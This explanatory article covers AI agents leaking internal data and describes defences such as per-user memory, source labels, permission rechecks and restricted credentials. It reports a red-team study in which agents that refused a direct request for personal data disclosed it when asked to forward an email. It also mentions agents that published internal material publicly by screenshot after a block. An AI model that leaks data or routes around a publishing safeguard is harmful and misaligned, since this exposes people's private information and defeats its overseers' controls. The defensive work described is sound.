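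Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes a single case from ClawdINT.com, a public site where agents publish assessments of current events. One agent apparently had access to a security firm's internal platform. It published a well-written analysis based on relevant internal material and correctly named the source, but it did not take into account who would read the analysis.

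In a study by several American universities, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse agents that had persistent memory, email and access to files. According to TechRepublic's *'Agents of Chaos'*, agents that had refused a direct request for personal data disclosed the same data, including bank details and medical information, when asked to forward the email that contained it.

Using a more capable model may not prevent leaks. LeadDev reports a study of workplace agents in which, in up to 51 per cent of cases, leading models disclosed information that didn't belong in the context. More capable models in the study leaked more.

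### Separate stores, labels and rechecks

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache and memory. This stops Ben from receiving a colleague's answers or notes, and a mistake in one user's store affects only that user. But it doesn't remove Ben's own notes when he loses access to a document, and it has no effect on what his agent posts elsewhere. It also prevents a team's agent from learning from the whole team, which may be why the team wanted one.

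Labels can protect derived text that people share. The program that fetches the documents should write the label, because a model might leave out a source. A stored summary could look like this:

```json
{
  "text": "The launch will probably slip by a month.",
  "sources": [
    { "id": "report-3", "version": 4, "groups": ["engineering"] },
    { "id": "report-9", "version": 2, "groups": ["managers"] }
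  ]
}
```

A person has to pass the test for both sources to read this summary. The label should include every document the model received, since it may have used some without citing them. If an agent runs ten searches and receives 30 passages from each, its answer can depend on up to 300 passages, and a single restricted passage limits who can read the whole answer. Over a long conversation, this can leave almost no one except the person who asked with permission to read the agent's answers. Starting a new conversation for each task reduces this problem, provided the agent doesn't carry its notes over.

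A label from May can be out of date by July. The system can avoid this by storing the source identifiers and checking the current permissions whenever somebody opens the summary or the agent reads a note. When Ben leaves the falcon team, his agent's notes become unavailable at the same time as the files. This takes more work because a page of 20 summaries with ten sources each needs up to 200 checks, although the system can send them as one batch. If a source no longer exists, the system also has to withhold the summary or follow a rule, set in advance, for which permissions apply.

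Checking only a document's current permissions can also expose text that has since been deleted from it. Suppose payroll deletes the salaries from a document and then opens it to all staff. Every employee now passes the permission check, but a summary written last month still contains the salaries. The system therefore also has to compare versions, and rewrite or withhold any summary whose source has changed.

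Labels and rechecks stop working once text leaves the systems that apply them, such as when someone pastes a summary into an email or an agent takes a screenshot. The last place to stop this is the tool that posts a reply. It can compare the label with the readers of the destination and refuse to post if they don't match, without relying on the model. But in the screenshot case, the agents found another way to publish, so the company also has to restrict their credentials. If an agent's login can't create public repositories, the agent can't share a picture through one, regardless of what it decides about the picture.
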